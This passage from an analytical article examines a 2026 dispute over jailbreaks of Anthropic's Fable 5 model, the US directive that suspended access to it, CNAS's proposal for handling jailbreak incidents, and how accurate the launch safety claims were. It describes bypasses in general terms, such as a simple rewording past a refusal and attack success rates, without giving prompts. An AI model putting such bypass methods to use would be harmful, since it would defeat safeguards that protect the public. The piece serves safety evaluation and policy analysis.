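According to Axios's sources, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had shown officials how to reach parts of Mythos's abilities that threatened national security. Anthropic had called those abilities too dangerous for general release. An official told Axios that the government wasn't treating other models as threats because they fell below Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

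Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

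This is good evidence that Amazon's results weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique is safe. If weaker models could find every flaw in the test, the test couldn't show whether the same request would make Fable 5 reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Someone would have to try the technique on much harder code to learn that. Anthropic says its researchers worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence, but it doesn't describe such a test.

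Moussouris thought the premise was wrong. Defenders need AI to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her judgement carries weight because she had read the paper and has long experience with both vulnerability disclosure and export controls. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and an assessment from someone it hadn't chosen would help.

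Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so some kind of fix was possible. But Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is roughly the drawback she predicted. After the model returned, she wrote a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

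Some critics questioned the government's motives. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls before Fable's release. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. These are fair questions, but the answers wouldn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was, because officials with poor motives can still be right about a risk.

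The two sides also seem to have defined success differently. Anthropic had promised to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Fable 5 had failed by that standard before launch, because Anthropic's own card reported several successful bypasses.

### CNAS's proposal for the next incident

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while Fable 5 was still offline. The analysis takes no position on how severe Amazon's finding was. It argues that more jailbreaks are inevitable and that the government needs a standing process for judging them.

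Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. They would then assess its severity, share the result across government and decide what to publish. The response could range from a patch to cutting off public access. The agencies would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

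CNAS would grade severity on four axes that overlap with Anthropic's severity scale. The main difference is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a long conversation or an extended agentic task. CNAS didn't grade any of the Fable findings, but the published accounts allow a rough comparison between Amazon's finding and AISI's pre-launch jailbreak.

| Axis | Amazon's finding | AISI's jailbreak |
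|---|---|---|
| Universality | One kind of task, on several pieces of code | Questions in several areas of cyber offence |
| Depth | Several steps, some of them manual | Single answers, and sometimes several agentic steps |
| Unlocks | Flaws that other models also found, and one exploit demonstration | Not published in detail |
| Diffusion | Easy for anyone to type | Known to one expert team |

AISI's jailbreak looks broader, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the card three days before the directive. Amazon's was far easier to reproduce. The government had more reason to worry about AISI's finding if its concern was what experts could extract from the model, and about Amazon's if its concern was ordinary users. The public accounts of the directive don't show that officials compared the two.

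Testing Amazon's technique on other models would have helped more than any other part of CNAS's process. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work was central to the dispute, and a government laboratory could have checked it. But CNAS sets no deadline for the assessment and doesn't say whether a model should stay online in the meantime, which was the most urgent decision on June 12. If the *Post*'s report is correct, giving the NSA a leading role might also do little to reassure people who distrust the government's motives.

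When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff to work alongside government testers. These commitments would cover part of what CNAS proposed, but they are voluntary and apply to only one company.

### Was the launch claim false?

Based on the published evidence, the claim was true but narrow, and very easy to misread. It described what testers had found by a certain date, so a jailbreak discovered later couldn't make it false. In any case, neither Pliny's screenshots nor the accounts of Amazon's report establish a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards.

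Anthropic also judged more broadly, in the launch post, that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Amazon's later result counts slightly against that judgement, because a simple rewording got past a refusal within days. It would count more if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, but that remains unknown.

CyberScoop's report describes the 1,000 hours as testing of Fable 5 by internal and external red teams, but they came from outside participants in a bounty on Opus 4.8. The mistake is understandable because Anthropic didn't mention the substitute model in its launch post. Adding "on an older model with similar safeguards" could have prevented it.

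Anthropic's June 12 statement is less careful than the launch post. It says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, whereas the launch post limited this claim to long agentic tasks for outside organisations. AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions in more than one area of cyber offence, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of such questions it unlocked. If it unlocked most of them, many readers would call it universal for that kind of request.

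In the same statement, Anthropic says the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. Its automated attacker completed 5% of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, which supports the claim for Anthropic's own models. The unnamed partner also ranked Fable 5 first among the models it had tested. But AISI had warned against comparing its result with its tests of other safeguards, so the evidence for a claim about the whole industry is weak.

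Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials about Fable 5, and CNAS describes several companies as having jailbroken it, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Nobody has published what the other companies found, if they found anything separate, and such findings could still change this assessment.

AISI's final result matters even more. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the directive barred foreign nationals from using the model, which on its face included AISI's staff in Britain, so they may have had little chance to continue testing in the 18 days before Anthropic's statement.

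### Later findings

Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new cyber safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement from the government's side of the dispute is useful, but it is secondhand and includes no numbers. The new classifier's figure of over 99% is only a regression result for the technique Amazon reported.

Reports of a new jailbreak appeared almost at once. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relays a claim that researcher Vitto Rivabella made on X and calls it an online rumour. The claim cannot be classified without details of the harm and the method, and a check of the model's answers.

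Hall's post reports a more substantial result from 0DIN, the AI bug bounty programme behind the post. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on launch day, and 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The trend is encouraging, but the shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short, so the drop to 11 may be exaggerated. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the harms involved or the rule for success. The 11 jailbreaks may concern subjects other than cyber, so they don't contradict the unnamed partner's clean result on cyber requests. 0DIN also offers a scanning tool, which gives it some interest in showing that new models need scanning.

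FAR.AI's summer test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Franco (2026), however, put 7,826 harmful requests to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and concludes that even the best-tested models break reliably under sustained automated attack. That study covers ten categories of harm, so its conclusion isn't specifically about the cyber classifiers.

Over the summer, Anthropic also rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, and it says it retrained the classifier to let through more harmless work. A biology result from June therefore may not apply to the Fable 5 that people used in the autumn.

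The cyber rules also changed, and Fable 5.1 users may now look for flaws in source code. Most of what Amazon's researchers did in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass, though getting the model to write a working exploit still would. However, Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, so a serious failure of its safeguards would matter at least as much.
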